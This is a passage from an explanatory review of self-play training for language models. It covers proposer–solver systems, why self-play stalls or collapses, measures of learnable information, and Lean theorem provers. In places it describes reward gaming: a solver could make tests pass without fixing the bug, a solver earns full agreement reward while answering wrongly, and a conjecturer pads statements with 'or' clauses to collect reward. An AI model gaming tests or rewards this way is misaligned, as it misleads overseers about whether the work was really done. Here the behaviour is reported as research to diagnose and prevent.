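Agents that act over several steps also need tasks, and tools can help check them. *Dr. Zero (2026)* trains a search agent with a proposer that writes questions and a solver that searches for the answers. The answers are short enough for a program to compare with the expected text. The paper reports that the agent matched or exceeded strong agents trained on human questions. *Agent0* also starts with two copies of one model, and makes tool use part of their contest.

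*MM-Zero (2026)* extends the method to models that interpret images. Such a model normally needs some pictures to start with, so the system adds a third role, a *coder*, to the proposer and solver. The proposer describes a picture and writes questions about it, the coder writes a program that draws it, and the solver answers from the drawing. The paper reports better visual reasoning on a wide range of tests. But a picture drawn by a short program is much tidier than a photograph, so the results don't show that the method could teach a model to interpret a street scene.

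*G-Zero (2026)* applies self-play to open-ended writing, and *LongZero (2026)*, from October, targets reasoning over long documents. *J-Zero (2026)* develops the judge together with the other roles.

Software repair suits self-play because, as with programming puzzles, running code can check the answers. One copy of a model can plant a bug in a working program, another can try to fix it, and the program's tests can check the repair. This is closer to useful work than predicting the output of an invented function, but the check is weaker because a test suite covers only the behaviour somebody thought to test. A solver that makes the tests pass without fixing the bug gets the same reward as one that fixes it.

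## Why self-play in language models stalls or collapses

R-Zero and SCOPE made their gains in three rounds of training, but such gains are sometimes lost in later rounds. In *R-Diverse*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) report that R-Zero raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average score on seven mathematics tests from 42.6% to 49.1% in three rounds, but that the score fell back to 42.9% after five. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for ten rounds in *Questioning the Questions*, and the model ended 11.6 points below its starting score. Researchers call a halt in improvement a *plateau* and a fall in performance, often to below the starting level, a *collapse*.

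Researchers have proposed several explanations for why self-play in language models stalls or collapses: the model trains on bad problems and agrees with itself on wrong answers, the problems it generates become too similar, or it can no longer learn anything from them.

### Retraining on a model's own text

Self-play differs from training a model on text it has written. In *Demystifying Mixed Outcomes of Self-Training*, Nakamura, Kiyomaru and colleagues (2026) trained OLMo-2 language models on their own text for several rounds, using various prompts and filters. Plain retraining did not improve the models' ability to predict text or their results on tasks at any of the sizes tested.

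This is to be expected if nothing sorts the good text from the bad. Suppose a model answers a question correctly in six of ten attempts. If it learns to imitate all ten, it will still be right 60% of the time. If a checker first removes the four wrong answers, imitating the rest makes the correct answer more likely.

Nakamura and colleagues suggest that self-improvement succeeds elsewhere because people design the process in a way that brings in outside intelligence. Their experiments don't test this directly, but the idea fits the Absolute Zero Reasoner, which uses a Python interpreter as a reliable outside check. R-Zero instead relies on a vote among the model's own answers, and the winning answer can be wrong.

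### Bad problems and false agreement

A self-play system can go wrong in how it rewards answers or in which problems it trains on. Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) varied the two separately in *Survive or Collapse*. They had Qwen3-4B-Base write short Python programs and predict their output, much as the Absolute Zero Reasoner does. A *data gate* filtered these self-made problems before training. It ran each program twice and admitted it only if it worked and gave the same output both times. With the gate off, the system trained on anything it could read as a problem.

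The solver made 16 attempts at each problem. Its reward depended either on the true output or only on agreement among the attempts. Under the agreement reward, an answer that appeared in $k$ of the 16 attempts earned $k/16$.

Suppose the correct output is 8, but 12 of 16 attempts produce 7 and the other 4 produce 8. The wrong answers earn 0.75 each and the correct ones 0.25, so training makes 7 more likely. Once all 16 attempts produce 7, each earns the maximum reward of 16/16, or 1, so training has no difference in reward to learn from. If one attempt later produced 8, it would earn only 1/16, and training would make 8 less likely.

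The proposer's reward was the share of eight further attempts that failed. These attempts were marked against the true output if the proposer was informed, and against its own claimed output if it was uninformed. The table shows accuracy on new problems for the seven combinations Pu and colleagues ran. The last column comes from a second experiment, which used an artificial language with 15 operations on whole numbers.

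| Gate | Solver's reward | Proposer | Python | Artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | – | about 0.14 | about 0.53 |
| On | Truth | Informed | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| On | Agreement | Informed | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| On | Agreement | Uninformed | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| Off | Truth | Informed | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| Off | Truth | Uninformed | 0.006 | 0.58 |
| Off | Agreement | Informed | 0.002 | 0.38 |
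| Off | Agreement | Uninformed | 0.007 | 0.18 |

In Python, the gate mattered far more than the reward. Accuracy fell almost to zero under every reward without the gate, but reached 0.67 with it, even for a solver that never learned the true outputs. In the runs with an agreement reward and no gate, the solver was earning nearly the full reward after about 200 steps while getting almost everything wrong.

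Rewarding predictions that matched a program's actual output also failed, because some Python programs can produce different output each time they run. For example, a program that prints a set of words may print them in a different order next time, so a sensible prediction can be marked wrong. Without the gate to filter them out, such programs filled the training data.

Pu and colleagues conclude that no reward they tested is enough without the gate. But their proposer's reward is highest when every attempt fails, which encourages it to write unpredictable programs. In the Absolute Zero Reasoner, the proposer gets no reward for a problem that the solver never solves. Pu and colleagues did not test a reward of that kind, which might have done better without the gate.

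Results from the artificial language limit the conclusion further. Every valid expression in that language evaluates to exactly one whole number, so a problem can't be ambiguous. Models trained on it with a truth-based solver reward did not collapse when the gate was off. They scored 0.50 and 0.58, which is close to the starting level, given that chance alone moves a score on 150 test problems by about 0.04. Training therefore seems to need unambiguous problems, which can come from a filter or from the language itself. With the agreement reward and no gate, models collapsed in both experiments.

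### Why a better-informed proposer made things worse

With the agreement reward and no gate, the Python model collapsed faster when its proposer was informed. Pu and colleagues explain that an informed proposer writes cleaner programs, which make it easier for all 16 of the solver's attempts to settle on one answer. The solver is rewarded for agreement, so it reaches false agreement sooner. The proposer's information about the correct answers doesn't help, because the solver's reward doesn't use it.

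The explanation is plausible but incomplete. With the gate on, the model trained only on clean programs and did not collapse. In the artificial language, the model with the informed proposer also finished with higher accuracy, 0.38 against 0.18. The faster collapse may be specific to the Python task, or even to this pair of runs.

### How strict the gate has to be

Pu and colleagues then let a fixed share of the rejected programs into training, using the agreement reward and the uninformed proposer. At 5%, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training problems widened from 0.16 to 0.44, but accuracy on new problems barely changed (0.674 to 0.668). Accuracy on new problems was still 0.651 at 20%, but only 0.004 at 40%.

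A broader average over several kinds of test did not show this collapse. With 40% of rejected programs admitted, the average was 0.329, slightly above its starting value of 0.313.

When the researchers kept the gate strict for 150 steps and then admitted 5% of rejected programs, accuracy was 0.481 at step 500, compared with 0.686 under a strict gate. Puzzlingly, admitting the same share from the beginning had done almost no damage. Errors may be more harmful when they enter later, or individual runs may vary a lot.

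Even with a strict gate, the model eventually stopped improving. It learned quickly for about 160 steps, then more slowly from stored problems until about step 440. By the end, fewer than 1% of the proposer's outputs qualified for training. Loosening the gate didn't help, because the proposer was running out of new problems of suitable difficulty.

### Invalid questions in mathematics

R-Zero can't filter its questions by running them as code, because they are mathematics problems in ordinary language. Li, Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model from OpenAI, examine 200 of R-Zero's questions from each of five rounds. The share of valid questions fell from 76.5% to 39.5% over those rounds. Invalid questions had faults such as missing conditions or contradictory assumptions.

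R-Zero's own filter made this worse. It keeps a question only if the most common answer accounts for 30–80% of attempts, and in round five 27.6% of the questions it kept were valid. The filter removes valid questions that the model has mastered, because nearly all the attempts agree, and it keeps invalid questions that split the attempts.

To test whether invalid questions do harm, the researchers trained the same model on two sets of 1,273 questions. The sets shared 766 valid questions. The other 507 were invalid in one set and repaired by GPT-5.6-Sol in the other. The average mathematics score was 46.5% with the invalid questions and 49.9% with the repaired ones. GPT-5.6-Sol is a stronger model, so some of that difference may come from its skill at writing questions.

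Their remedy, R-Quest, first trains the solver to answer "INVALID" when a question is faulty. If the solver gives that answer in more than half of its attempts, the proposer loses reward and the question stays out of training. R-Quest also rejects repeated types of question. After ten rounds, the model scored 5.75 points above its starting level, its best result of the run. But the solver learned to spot faults from examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol, so the method needs outside help at the start.

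Making a model try more varied answers is a weaker remedy. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) finds that this keeps more correct answers among the model's attempts, but does not find that it can overturn a wrong majority or repair a model that has already collapsed.

### Questions that only look different

A model can also write valid questions that are nearly all the same. R-Zero tries to prevent this by penalizing questions whose wording resembles that of others in the same batch. Li, He and colleagues found that this rule doesn't compare new questions with those from earlier rounds, and that it misses questions that use different words for the same calculation, such as one about chickens and rabbits and another about cars and wheels.

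R-Zero's repetition penalty went down during training while actual repetition went up. The researchers used GPT-4o to compare each new question with the three most similar earlier ones. The share that repeated an earlier question rose from 71% to 84%.

Li, Huang and colleagues found the same problem within a single round. In a sample of 200 questions that passed the filter in round five, the three most common types made up 59.5%. R-Zero, which groups questions by wording, had split the largest type into 22 groups. Splitting a type lowers the penalty on its questions, because the penalty equals a group's share of the batch. If 44 of 100 questions share a type, each should lose 0.44 points, but if R-Zero splits them into 22 pairs, each loses only 0.02.

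Li, He and colleagues designed R-Diverse to compare questions by how one would solve them:

1. A coding model turns each question into a short Python program, replacing things like apples with general variables.
2. A second model represents the program as a list of numbers, so that similar programs get similar lists.
3. The system compares this list with those of other questions in the batch and of all the questions it has stored from earlier rounds.

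If $m$ is a new question's similarity to the closest stored question and $a$ is its average similarity to all of them, the penalty for repeating earlier rounds is

$$0.5\,[m-0.5]_+ + 0.5\,[a-0.25]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise. A question with $m=0.9$ and $a=0.35$ loses 0.25 points, half of the most it can earn for difficulty. The first term discourages near-copies, and the second discourages questions from familiar territory in general. The solver also practises some stored questions again, so that it doesn't forget them.

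With R-Diverse, the 4B model improved in all five rounds and reached 52.6% in mathematics. The share of repeated questions fell from 59% to 53%, which is lower than R-Zero's but still more than half. The model reached 49.6% without the comparison with earlier rounds and the renewed practice, and 50.5% when the system compared wording instead of solutions.

*OCNR* (one-class novelty rewards) describes a similar remedy. It trains a detector on the problems the solver has already practised and penalizes the proposer for writing ones the detector recognizes. Because the detector uses the solver's internal representation of the problems, it measures whether a problem is new to the solver rather than just worded differently.

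A comparison by Li, Huang and colleagues suggests that both remedies have a smaller effect than the original R-Diverse results imply. The table gives each method's best average mathematics score in five rounds.

| Method | Score of Qwen3-4B-Base |
|---|---|
| Before self-play | 46.2% |
| R-Zero | 49.1% |
| OCNR | 49.6% |
| R-Diverse | 49.8% |
| R-Quest | 51.6% |

R-Diverse gained 3.7 points in this evaluation, compared with ten in its designers' tests, partly because the starting model scored higher here. Its lead over R-Zero shrank from 3.5 points to 0.7. But the table uses each method's best round, so it doesn't show how well OCNR and R-Diverse prevent later decline, which is their main purpose.

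### Bugs that nobody would write

In code repair, the problems a model creates for itself can drift away from useful ones even when the check works properly. In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair*, Choi, Kaya and colleagues (2026) trained one model both to plant bugs in working programs and to fix them. They rewarded it for planting bugs that made a test fail and that it could fix in only some attempts.

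The model became better at repairing bugs it had introduced itself, but on bugs written by people it improved at first and then got worse. A program can be made to fail a test in many ways, few of which resemble a programmer's mistakes. The tests check only whether the program works, so they can't distinguish realistic bugs from unrealistic ones.

Choi and colleagues then added 900 reference bugs from people and other language models. The model sometimes practised on these, and it earned extra reward when its own bugs resembled them. On average, it fixed about 36% of bugs, up from about 29% with ordinary self-play. The gain was 11 percentage points for bugs from language models and 3.4 for bugs that people had written or edited.

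The reference bugs came from the same four sources as the test bugs, though from different programs. The results therefore show that examples can steer self-play towards a known target, but not that the model would also handle kinds of bug missing from the examples.

### Running out of things to learn

Variety doesn't guarantee progress either, because a model can't learn anything from random problems, however varied they are. In a position paper, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that self-play stalls when the additional data it produces gives the model nothing more to learn.

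One argument is that self-play stalls because the same model writes the problems, solves them and often judges the answers. Everything comes from the same weights, and reprocessing information doesn't create more of it in the usual mathematical sense. A model with limited computing power can still learn from its own problems, because some tasks are much easier in one direction than in the other. A computer can quickly multiply two large prime numbers, but recovering them from the product can be practically impossible. The Absolute Zero Reasoner's abduction puzzles rely on the same difference in difficulty.

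The solver learns from this only if the backward step is within its reach. If the step is far too hard, the answers look like random noise. Liu and colleagues therefore want the data to contain more learnable structure each round, which harder problems or higher rewards don't guarantee.

To measure learnable structure, they use *epiplexity*, which Finzi and colleagues had proposed earlier in 2026. The idea is to find the most compact way to record some data $X$ by first describing a model $P$ that predicts it and then recording whatever $P$ fails to predict:

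$$\text{total length}=L(P)-\mathbb E\,[\log_2 P(X)].$$

Here $L(P)$ is the length of the model's description, and the rest, $-\mathbb E\,[\log_2 P(X)]$, is the average length of what remains unpredictable. Let $P^{*}$ be the model with the smallest total among those within size limit $C$ and per-answer computing limit $T$. Epiplexity is the length of its description, $S_{C,T}(X)=L(P^{*})$, which measures how much structure there is to learn.

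A page of only sevens has low epiplexity, since a very short description is enough to predict all of it. A record of coin tosses also has low epiplexity, because no description helps to predict the tosses. A set of working programs has more, since someone who learned the language's rules and programmers' habits could predict much of it.

In practice, the researchers train a model on the data and add up how much its predictions improve. For each *token* (a word or piece of a word), they compare the probability $q_i$ that the model gave it at first sight with the probability $r_i$ that it gives after training:

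$$S\approx\sum_i\log_2\frac{r_i}{q_i}.$$

A token contributes 2 bits if its probability rises fourfold, from 1/8 to 1/2, and nothing if the model could never predict it better than it did at first.

Liu and colleagues applied this to puzzles like those the Absolute Zero Reasoner writes. Puzzles from stronger proposers contained more learnable information. The measured amount first rose and then fell as the solver got larger. They attribute the fall to large models memorizing the data instead of learning its structure.

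They then trained a 3B model by self-play for nine rounds. The solver's reward rose for all three kinds of puzzle, but epiplexity did not rise steadily. For puzzles that ask for a program, it moved back and forth between about 77 thousand bits and about 460 thousand, ending at 474 thousand. The researchers see this as evidence that a rising reward can hide a lack of real progress.

However, the numbers jump between two levels instead of drifting, and the other two kinds of puzzle show the same pattern. The jumps could be a side effect of the method, because the researchers measure after whichever pass through the data gives the most compact total description. Switching passes could therefore produce a jump even if the puzzles had hardly changed. The experiment supports their warning about rewards only if the measure is reliable, and they acknowledge that nobody has validated it widely yet.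 They also note that some learnable structure may be useless for the task.

### An early warning

Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, use a simpler measure with a more practical purpose. After each round, they train a small language model on the questions and answers from that round, then test how well it predicts those of the next. The *learnable information gain* of round $t$ is

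$$C_t=\bar\ell(\mathcal D_t)-\bar\ell(\mathcal D_{t-1}),$$

where $\mathcal D_t$ is the data from round $t$ and $\bar\ell$ is the small model's average prediction error. If the error is 2.0 on the old data and 2.6 on the new, the gain is 0.6. If both are 2.0, the new round has apparently added nothing.

If the small model fits the old data perfectly, the gain equals

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_t\Vert p_{t-1})+H(p_t)-H(p_{t-1}).$$

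$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new distribution of text, $p_t$, is from the old one, and the entropy $H$ measures how unpredictable each distribution is. The gain can therefore be zero even when the new questions are different, if they are also less varied. Despite its name, the gain doesn't measure whether anything is learnable. A round of gibberish would get a high score because it would be hard to predict from the previous round.

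The measure was still useful as a warning in practice. Wang, Li and colleagues ran R-Zero for 15 rounds and tested the model eight times on each of 500 mathematics problems. The gain reached zero in round three, one round before accuracy peaked.

| Round | Average accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts | Different correct solutions per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 42.3% | 74.6% | 2.7 |
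| 4 | 43.0% | 75.4% | 2.6 |
| 8 | 38.3% | 68.6% | 2.1 |
| 15 | 28.9% | 55.6% | 1.4 |

After the peak, the model's accuracy fell. It found fewer ways to solve each problem and could no longer solve some of them at all. Other potential warning signs, such as how much the rewards varied, fluctuated but did not predict the decline.

All six methods that Wang, Li and colleagues followed for 15 rounds eventually declined, including R-Diverse and the Absolute Zero Reasoner. In each case, the gain fell below a tenth of its first value one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. A rule to stop after two such rounds in a row raised the average accuracy of the six from 39.0% to 46.3%. Using the test results to choose the best round would have added only 0.8 points. The rule is easy to apply, but it avoids collapse by ending self-play.

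### How to keep the problems informative

Liu and colleagues propose three ways to keep self-play going but test none of them. One is to make the proposer and the judge improve along with the solver. SCOPE offers some support, because its solver stopped improving after one round when the researchers froze the proposer. But R-Zero trains both the proposer and the solver and still collapses. Passing the solver's knowledge to the judge also wouldn't correct mistakes that the two share.

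They also suggest giving the model more weights or more time to reason as the problems become richer. This would help if the model had become too small to learn all it could from its problems. It would do little for the plateau that Pu and colleagues observed, where the proposer ran short of new problems. Their own finding that the largest solvers seemed to memorize the data also counts against relying on size alone.

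The best-supported proposal is to bring in outside information that addresses what the model currently gets wrong. Wang, Li and colleagues tried a version of this after their rule had ended self-play, training the model on outside problems that resembled its failures more than its successes and that it had not already absorbed. This raised the 4B model's average mathematics score from 53.6% to 55.7%. The reference bugs in code repair had a similar role. Outside material gives the model information that its weights don't contain, but someone has to supply it, so the model no longer trains only on its own problems.

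## Whether gains continue with more computing and amount to new abilities

Most of the collapses began with faulty problems or with wrong answers that the system accepted. Formal mathematics avoids both, so it is a fairer test of how far self-play can go. Researchers write statements and proofs in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every logical step. A flawed proof fails however convincing it looks, and a false statement has no valid proof to reward.

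Formal mathematics has an unlimited supply of statements to prove, and Lean can check a proof without an answer key. The winner of a Go game can also be determined reliably, but Go is a single game with a best strategy. If self-play stalls in formal mathematics, the cause can't be a bad check or a shortage of possible problems. But Lean doesn't check whether a statement is worth proving.

*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) treats theorems as points in a network, and writing a new one as a random step from one point to a neighbour. Its first result assumes infinitely many theorems and a condition on how well the steps connect them. The condition matters because an endless supply of statements doesn't help a system if no series of manageable steps leads from the theorems it can prove to the ones it can't.

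### Statements the prover can barely prove

The usual way to train a theorem prover is *expert iteration*. A model attempts a fixed set of statements, trains on the proofs that pass verification, and tries again. This stalls once the remaining statements are too hard. In *STP*, Dong and Ma (2025) describe a model that had proved about 11% of its training set. Only 131 of its 2.5 million attempts to prove the rest succeeded, which gave it almost nothing to learn from.

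In the Self-play Theorem Prover, one model has two roles. As the *conjecturer*, it reads a theorem with its proof and writes a related statement. As the *prover*, it tries 32 times to prove each of these conjectures and each unproved statement in the training set. The conjecturer then trains on the conjectures that the prover proved in at least one but no more than eight of the 32 attempts. In one case, the model read a proof that $1+x^2\le(1+x)^2$ for $x$ between 0 and 1, and wrote the harder statement that $1+x^n\le(1+x)^{2n}$ for every whole number $n\ge1$.

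Two more rules are meant to keep the conjectures useful. One removes the 20% whose proofs are shortest relative to their statements, because a long statement with a short proof is often complicated only on the surface. The other favours conjectures that resemble the unproved statements, to keep the model from producing conjectures on only one topic.

Dong and Ma started from a model that DeepSeek had trained on formal proofs. After 48 rounds and 241 million attempted proofs, the system had proved 28.5% of the roughly 89,000 statements in the LeanWorkbook collection. The previous best, from expert iteration, was 13.2%. In a second experiment with a different proof checker, at least 47% of the conjectures were provable, so the prover always had something to learn from.

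The score of 28.5% is closer to the maximum than it looks. The researchers examined 20 unproved statements by hand and found that 13 were impossible to prove, for example because the original problem left out an assumption. They estimate that the best possible score is between 39% and 69%. The gain was small on harder problems. The final model solved eight of 644 problems from the Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates, while the best earlier system solved six.

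### A guide for the conjecturer

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) ran self-play for more than 200 rounds on a fixed set of 3,323 target theorems. They argue that self-play plateaus because the conjecturer learns to write artificially complex statements that earn reward but don't help the solver. Their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, adds a third role, a *guide* that scores the conjectures.

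All three roles start as copies of one model with seven billion weights, DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B. Each round has four steps:

1. For every target theorem that is still unsolved, the conjecturer writes a related statement that should be easier to prove.
2. The solver makes eight attempts at each target and each conjecture, and Lean checks them.
3. The solver trains on its correct proofs, but only for statements it solved in half of its attempts or fewer.
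4. The conjecturer trains on a reward that multiplies a difficulty score by the guide's score.

If the solver proves a conjecture in a share $s$ of its attempts, the difficulty score is $1-s$. It is zero if every attempt failed or if the conjecture is among the easiest 30% of the batch. The guide rates the conjecture's relevance to the target, $r$, from 0 to 5 and the complexity of its conclusion, $c$, from 0 to 4. It also sets $d$ to 1 if the conjecture includes assumptions it doesn't need, and to 0 otherwise. Its score is

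$$R_{\text{guide}}=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if }c\ge3,\\ \max\left(0,\;r+(2-c)+(1-d)\right) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Suppose a conjecture has a relevance of 4, a complexity of 1 and no unnecessary assumptions. Under the guide, it scores $4+1+1=6$ points. If the solver proves it in two of eight attempts, the reward is $0.75\times6=4.5$, out of a possible 7. If its complexity were 3, the reward would be zero regardless of its relevance.

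The name "self-guided" overstates the model's independence. The researchers did a long trial run, looked for flaws in the conjectures, and instructed the guide to mark down conjectures that had them. They also used examples from an OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, to teach the guide the answer format. The experiment shows that a model can apply such a rubric to a very large number of conjectures, but not that it would have noticed the flaws itself.

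### What each part contributes

When Bailey and colleagues removed the guide, the conjecturer eventually generated far more statements that the solver could prove. But more than 80% of them had an "or" in the conclusion, compared with fewer than 10% of the target theorems, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times the normal length. Proving "A or B or C" only requires proving one of the three, so extra alternatives can make a statement more confusing without adding much mathematics. Lean couldn't prevent this, because the statements were true and the proofs were valid.

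| Version | Result on the target theorems |
|---|---|
| Full method | Best, with a projected limit of 67.1% solved |
| No guide | Slightly worse throughout, with a projected limit of 65.5% |
| Conjecturer never trained | Worse than both, but better than reinforcement learning alone |
| No guide, and conjecturer doesn't see the targets | No better than reinforcement learning alone |

The solver soon mastered the statements an untrained conjecturer could write, and then ran short of useful practice. A conjecturer that didn't see the target statements kept producing difficult ones, but practising on them didn't help the solver prove any of the targets, so difficulty alone is a poor guide to what a model should practise.

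The solver also has to keep varying its answers. With one popular training method, its attempts at a given statement became nearly identical, so they usually all succeeded or all failed. The conjecturer gets no reward in either case, so it stopped learning, and self-play did no better than the same training method without it.

### Whether the curve has a limit

To estimate where the gains would end, Bailey and colleagues fitted the share of targets solved so far, $R_C$, to the curve

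$$R_C=R_0+(A-R_0)\,\frac{1}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

$C$ is the number of attempts the model has generated, $R_0$ is the share solved at the start, $C_{\text{mid}}$ sets the curve's position and $B$ sets its steepness. As $C$ grows, the fraction approaches 1 and the share solved approaches $A$. Suppose $R_0$ is 40%, $A$ is 67%, $B$ is 1 and $C_{\text{mid}}$ is one million. Each tripling of attempts then adds less than the one before, with the share solved at about 54% after one million attempts, 60% after three million, 64% after nine million and 66% after 27 million.

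The formula assumes a limit, but the data determine how high it is, and it could have been near 100%. The estimated limit of 67.1% is 7% higher than for the best method without self-play, and the full system passed that method's projected limit in fewer than 80 rounds. On this evidence, self-play raised the limit, but about a third of the theorems would remain unsolved however long training continued. Some of these may be false, since the researchers relied on other AI models to find and remove faulty ones.

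The estimated limit varies by about 1.1% depending on which data points go into the fit. The guide's advantage of 1.6 percentage points is only a little larger, so the evidence that the guide raises the limit is weak. The estimate also applies only to a model of this size with a guide that never learns. The researchers expect larger models and a trainable guide to do better, but they tested neither.

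### A small model against a large one

After about 200 rounds, the 7B model had solved more of the target theorems than DeepSeek's 671B model did with four attempts at each. But by then the 7B model had made about 1,600 attempts at each theorem and had learned from its successes along the way. Its score counts every theorem it solved in any round.

The larger model has about 96 times as many weights. Even if each of its attempts counted as 96 attempts by the small model, four attempts would equal only about 380. The comparison shows that long practice on a particular set of problems can make up for a model's smaller size, but not that the small model became better at mathematics than the larger one. Testing that would require giving both models the same number of attempts at theorems that neither had practised.

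### AlphaProof's practice on variants

DeepMind's AlphaProof is the best-known system that learns by having Lean check its proofs. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta et al., 2025) describes three stages of training. A network first learned from about 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then from about 300,000 steps in human-written Lean proofs. Finally, it practised proving or disproving statements using a search like AlphaZero's, and learned from the results.

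A language model produced the statements by translating about a million human-written problems into some 80 million formal ones. Even a mistranslated problem was a valid exercise, because AlphaProof could try to disprove it.

For a very hard problem, AlphaProof trains further on variants of the problem before answering. A language model writes a large number of these variants, such as simpler or more general versions. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof used this method to solve three of the five problems outside geometry, after two to three days of practice on each. One was the hardest in the competition, which only five human contestants solved. People translated the competition problems into Lean by hand, and another model suggested possible answers where a problem asked for one.

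The table shows how AlphaProof's results depended on the computing spent on each problem. A TPU day is one day on one TPU chip.

| Computing per problem | Past Olympiad problems solved | Putnam problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 TPU minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 TPU hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Practice on variants, 50 TPU days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Practice on variants, 500 TPU days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

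Scores rose at every step, but using 1,000 times as much computing, from 12 hours to 500 days, added only about 15 percentage points on each test.

People supplied the problems for AlphaProof's main training, so it was not really self-play. Hubert and colleagues point out that mathematics, unlike a board game, has no single starting position from which self-play could reach every other position. Like AlphaZero, AlphaProof learns from its own searches. Its practice on variants comes closer to self-play, since an AI system writes the exercises, but Bailey and colleagues note that the writer was a fixed Gemini model. It could not learn which exercises helped, and in their own experiment an untrained conjecturer did worse than a trained one.

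Hubert and colleagues also acknowledge that competition problems use a known set of mathematical concepts, while research requires new ones. An unlimited supply of statements about existing concepts doesn't provide new concepts.

### New abilities or more reliable ones

A model's score can rise after training because it has learned to solve new problems, or because it more reliably solves problems it could already solve occasionally. Researchers try to separate the two with *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^k$.

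In a hypothetical test with two problems, training makes the model much better at the first, but it can no longer solve the second, which it occasionally solved before.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt, first problem | 20% | 90% |
| Success per attempt, second problem | 2% | 0% |
| Average with one attempt (pass@1) | 11% | 45% |
| Average with 100 attempts (pass@100) | 93% | 50% |

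With one attempt the trained model looks four times as good, but with 100 attempts the untrained model is well ahead.

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue and colleagues (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning with automatic checks did better than their base models when both had few attempts at a problem, but worse when both had many. This held in mathematics, coding and questions about images. The base models could also already produce the kind of reasoning the trained models used. The researchers conclude that this training doesn't take a model beyond its base, whereas imitating a stronger model can add new patterns of reasoning. They did not study self-play in particular, but systems such as the Absolute Zero Reasoner train their solvers in the same general way.

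Pass@k can overstate a base model's ability when the answers are short. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing has a 63% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,000 attempts. This objection does not apply to the finding about the models' reasoning.

The idea of a limit set by the base model also has a problem. A language model normally gives every possible text some tiny probability, so with unlimited attempts it would eventually write any proof. In practice, what matters is how many attempts the base model would need. If it would need a hundred, training has made an existing ability more reliable, but if it would need a trillion, it makes little sense to say that the ability was already there.

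*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues, against Yue and colleagues, that training on a suitable sequence of tasks can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model. The long self-play runs in Lean provide a cleaner test, because a model can't produce a valid proof of a hard theorem by guessing a number. Dong and Ma compared three versions of DeepSeek's prover on miniF2F, a set of problems at high-school competition level.

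| Version | 128 attempts | 3,200 attempts | 25,600 attempts | 102,400 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.4% | 53.3% | – | – |
| After DeepSeek's reinforcement learning | 51.6% | 54.9% | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| After self-play | 61.2% | 65.0% | 67.6% | – |

The starting model didn't catch up with the self-play model as the number of attempts increased. It trailed by 10.8 percentage points at 128 attempts and by 11.7 at 3,200. The self-play model also proved more with 128 attempts than the version trained by ordinary reinforcement learning did with 102,400.

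This counts against the idea that self-play only makes existing abilities more reliable, but the comparison has flaws. The final model also trained on human-written proofs from Lean's library, and its practice statements included a companion set to miniF2F. A version trained without that set scored lower, though its lead over the starting model still grew, from 6.8 to 7.8 points. On a set of college-level problems, the full version's lead shrank slightly, from 3.6 to 2.9 points. The starting model might still catch up after millions of attempts.

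The newer experiment by Bailey and colleagues supports the same conclusion. Reinforcement learning alone failed to solve 1,346 of the target theorems in roughly 1,200 attempts at each. Self-Guided Self-Play solved nearly 10% of these. However, it had about twice as many attempts in total, and the researchers chose these theorems because a single run of reinforcement learning had failed on them, so a second run would probably have solved a few too.

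### Starting from random weights

All of these provers had learned from human mathematics before self-play began. *Self-Play Pretraining with Zero Data* (Cowsik, Dolev and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far of whether self-play can produce abilities without human data. The test starts with two small networks with random weights. One, the *generator*, writes short programs, which a computer runs to produce sequences of bytes (numbers from 0 to 255). The other, the *learner*, trains to predict each byte from the ones before it. The programming language has no syntax errors, so every program runs.

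The generator can't simply earn a reward for sequences that are hard to predict, because it could fill them with random bytes. Its reward instead depends on whether a sequence would teach the learner more of what it has recently been learning. Apart from a factor that rescales each weight, the reward is

$$r=\left|\,g\cdot(\theta_{\text{half}}-\theta_{\text{now}})\,\right|,$$

where $\theta_{\text{now}}$ is the learner's current weights and $\theta_{\text{half}}$ is its weights halfway through training so far. The gradient $g$ shows how changing each weight would affect the learner's error on the new sequence.

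Suppose the learner has only two weights and $\theta_{\text{half}}-\theta_{\text{now}}$ is $(3,0)$. A sequence with gradient $(2,0)$ earns 6. A sequence with gradient $(0,2)$ earns nothing, because it involves only the second weight, which hasn't changed since the halfway point. A sequence the learner has already mastered has a gradient near zero, so it also earns almost nothing.

Cowsik and colleagues then tested the learner on human text, images, music and other data it had never been trained on. The table gives the prediction error, in bits per byte, for the averaged predictions of four learners with one million weights each. Assigning equal probability to all 256 byte values would score 8.

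| Data | After self-play | After training on random programs |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 5.34 | 7.75 |
| Computer code in C | 4.16 | 7.92 |
| Images | 5.96 | 7.83 |
| Melodies | 2.20 | 7.09 |
| Human DNA | 2.29 | 3.02 |

The learner had evidently picked up patterns that occur in many kinds of data, and it did so because the generator learned which programs to write. But its predictions are still crude. Using only the frequency of each character in English, one could predict text at roughly 4.5 bits per byte, which is better than this small learner does.

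The error fell predictably as Cowsik and colleagues increased the computing, and they fitted it to

$$L(C)=E+A\,C^{-\alpha}.$$

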